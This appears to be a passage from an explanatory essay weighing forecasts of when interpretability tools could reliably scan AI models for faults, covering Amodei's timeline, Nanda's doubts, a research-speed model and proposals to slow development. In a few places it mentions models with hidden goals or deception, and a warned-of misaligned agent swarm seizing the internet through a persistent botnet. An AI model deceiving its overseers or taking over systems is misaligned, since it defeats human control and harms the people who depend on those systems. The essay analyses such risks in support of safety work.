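The shortage of confirmed examples may be the hardest obstacle to remove. AI agents can help plant thousands of faults, but a fault that arose naturally becomes a confirmed example only after somebody has found it and established what it was. More computing power would help with the search, but it wouldn't settle disputes about a model's motives.

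Full coverage may also be impossible. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata's results are some evidence against this possibility. If it is true, a scan might still detect known faults, but a scan for unknown faults would always have a large blind spot.

The field's history is another reason for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the excitement of 2023 had turned to confusion by 2024–2025, and interest has since revived. A forecast that extends the current trend therefore depends heavily on when it is made, and Amodei made his forecast four weeks after a major success.

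Nanda told Wiblin about an earlier success that looked weaker on closer inspection. Researchers in David Bau's group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed what it knew. But later work found that if someone said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had apparently made the new fact so strong that it overrode everything else, including the old fact, which was still there. Nanda thinks the original work was valuable, but that several explanations often fit the same result, and finding the right one takes time that a forecast can easily leave out.

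### Whether AI speeds up the scan or the models more

AI assistance could shorten this work greatly, but it also speeds up the development of the models that researchers want to scan. According to a company figure included in the complaints about Anthropic that thezvi discusses, Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. In November, he still thought it couldn't do this.

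A simple model shows what matters in this race. Let *R* be the work remaining before a reliable scan, measured in years at the 2026 pace. Let *s* be the speed of interpretability research compared with 2026, and let *g* be the amount of extra work that new models create each year. The time until the scan is then

*T* = *R* / (*s* − *g*)

If *s* is no larger than *g*, the scan never arrives. Suppose eight years of work remain and AI triples the speed of research (*s* = 3). If new models add one year of work annually (*g* = 1), the scan takes 8/(3 − 1) = 4 years and arrives at the end of 2030, well within Amodei's range. If they add two and a half years of work annually, it takes 16 years, which is beyond his range.

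Suppose AI doubles both *s* and *g* in the first case. The scan takes two years instead of four, but the models change twice as fast, so they have changed just as much by the time it arrives. Equal acceleration helps Amodei win his bet, but it doesn't help the scan arrive before models reach a given level of danger. That would require AI to speed up interpretability more than it speeds up the models.

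AI might speed up interpretability research enough to make five to ten years plausible. Describing neurons suits current AI very well, because researchers can divide the work among thousands of agents and test the results automatically. Interpretability also starts from a small base, so it could grow quickly. But capabilities research has clear scores to improve, many more people and much more computing power, and companies earn money from a better model as soon as they sell access to it.

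Anthropic's figures can't settle this because they don't separate interpretability from the company's other research. Developers could help by publishing the same measurements for interpretability alone. AI will probably help most with tasks that have checkable answers, so it should speed up work on detecting known faults more than work on detecting unknown ones. An agent can test whether a neuron responds to V shapes, but it has no similar test for whether a model has any hidden goals.

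### Forecasts, goals and hopes

Few researchers have put dates on a scan, and several statements that sound like forecasts are closer to hopes.

| Date | Who | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Amodei | A reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, on the current trajectory | Conditional forecast |
| April 2025 | Anthropic | Reliable detection of most model problems by 2027 | Goal |
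| July 2025 | Nanda | No path in sight to deep, reliable understanding before companies deploy human-level AI | Forecast without a date |
| October 2026 | Cammarata | Interpretability might be far more tractable than assumed, "possibly in the near term" | Hope |

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, is another optimist. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he calls it "very, very possible" to understand a large language model deeply, after admitting that he is very biased. He was asked whether it could be done, so his answer isn't a forecast of when. Amodei also has a stake in interpretability. His essay says that Anthropic invests in startups in the field and will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

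Nanda and Amodei disagree less about intermediate progress than the table suggests. Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview that detecting 90 percent of the concepts a model is using, 90 percent of the time, should help people muddle through when combined with other techniques. Tools that good might well detect known faults. Nanda is mainly pessimistic about reaching the much higher reliability that developers would need to rule out deception.

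Opinions about Cammarata's results are similarly divided. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi accepts that the results make some tasks look easier but denies that they mean interpretability will soon be solved.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, says Amodei has been largely accurate about when certain AI capabilities would arrive. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was about 20 to 40 percent. His forecast about scans could come true in a similar way, with a tool that works well at the company that developed it but isn't used anywhere else.

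Amodei doesn't seem to have publicly revised the five-to-ten-year figure in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still gives interpretability an important role, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. His view of how fast the models are improving has changed more.

On this evidence, detecting known faults by 2035 is plausible, and probably more likely than not if AI agents do most of the routine work. Detecting unknown faults by 2030 looks unlikely, since nobody has yet found a convincing way even to measure it. The period from 2030 to 2035 is much harder to judge, because AI systems may be doing most of the research by then.

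### Whether it would come in time

Even if Amodei's forecast is right, the scan could come too late. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast puts the scan in April 2030 at the earliest, at least two and a half years later.

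In 2025 he hoped for a lead of one or two years over China, part of which developers could use for interpretability. According to Mathur, he now estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally 6 to 12 months. Even using all of a 12-month lead would cover less than half of the two and a half years.

A single company has even less time to spare, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in such a close race and says he will extend it if Anthropic hasn't made enough progress by January. The gap between his botnet warning and the earliest date for the scan is more than 20 times as long as a six-week delay.

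Amodei therefore wants companies and governments to slow down together. His plan from September starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, so that rivals can trust one another's commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability as one of the things he wants developers to work on with the extra time.

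He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This claim is about alignment work in general, so it doesn't imply that a brain scan would be ready after two years.

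A slowdown is politically difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's response called it a "Cold War playbook". Since then, Amodei writes, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. He also welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but none of these measures limits how fast AI is developed.

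Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, has the opposite worry, that Amodei's plan would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would keep them in check.

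The part of the plan most relevant to a scan is a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Under a 90-day rule with the same exemption, interpretability researchers could use each new model for three months before capabilities researchers could, which would raise *s* relative to *g*. Anthropic is also assessing the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitoring before it uses them in training. Rejecting the ones that made models harder to read would lower *g* directly.

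Both measures depend on how developers define safety work. An agent that maps a model's neurons to look for deception may also find ways to make the model more capable, and a company in a close race would have a strong incentive to use them.
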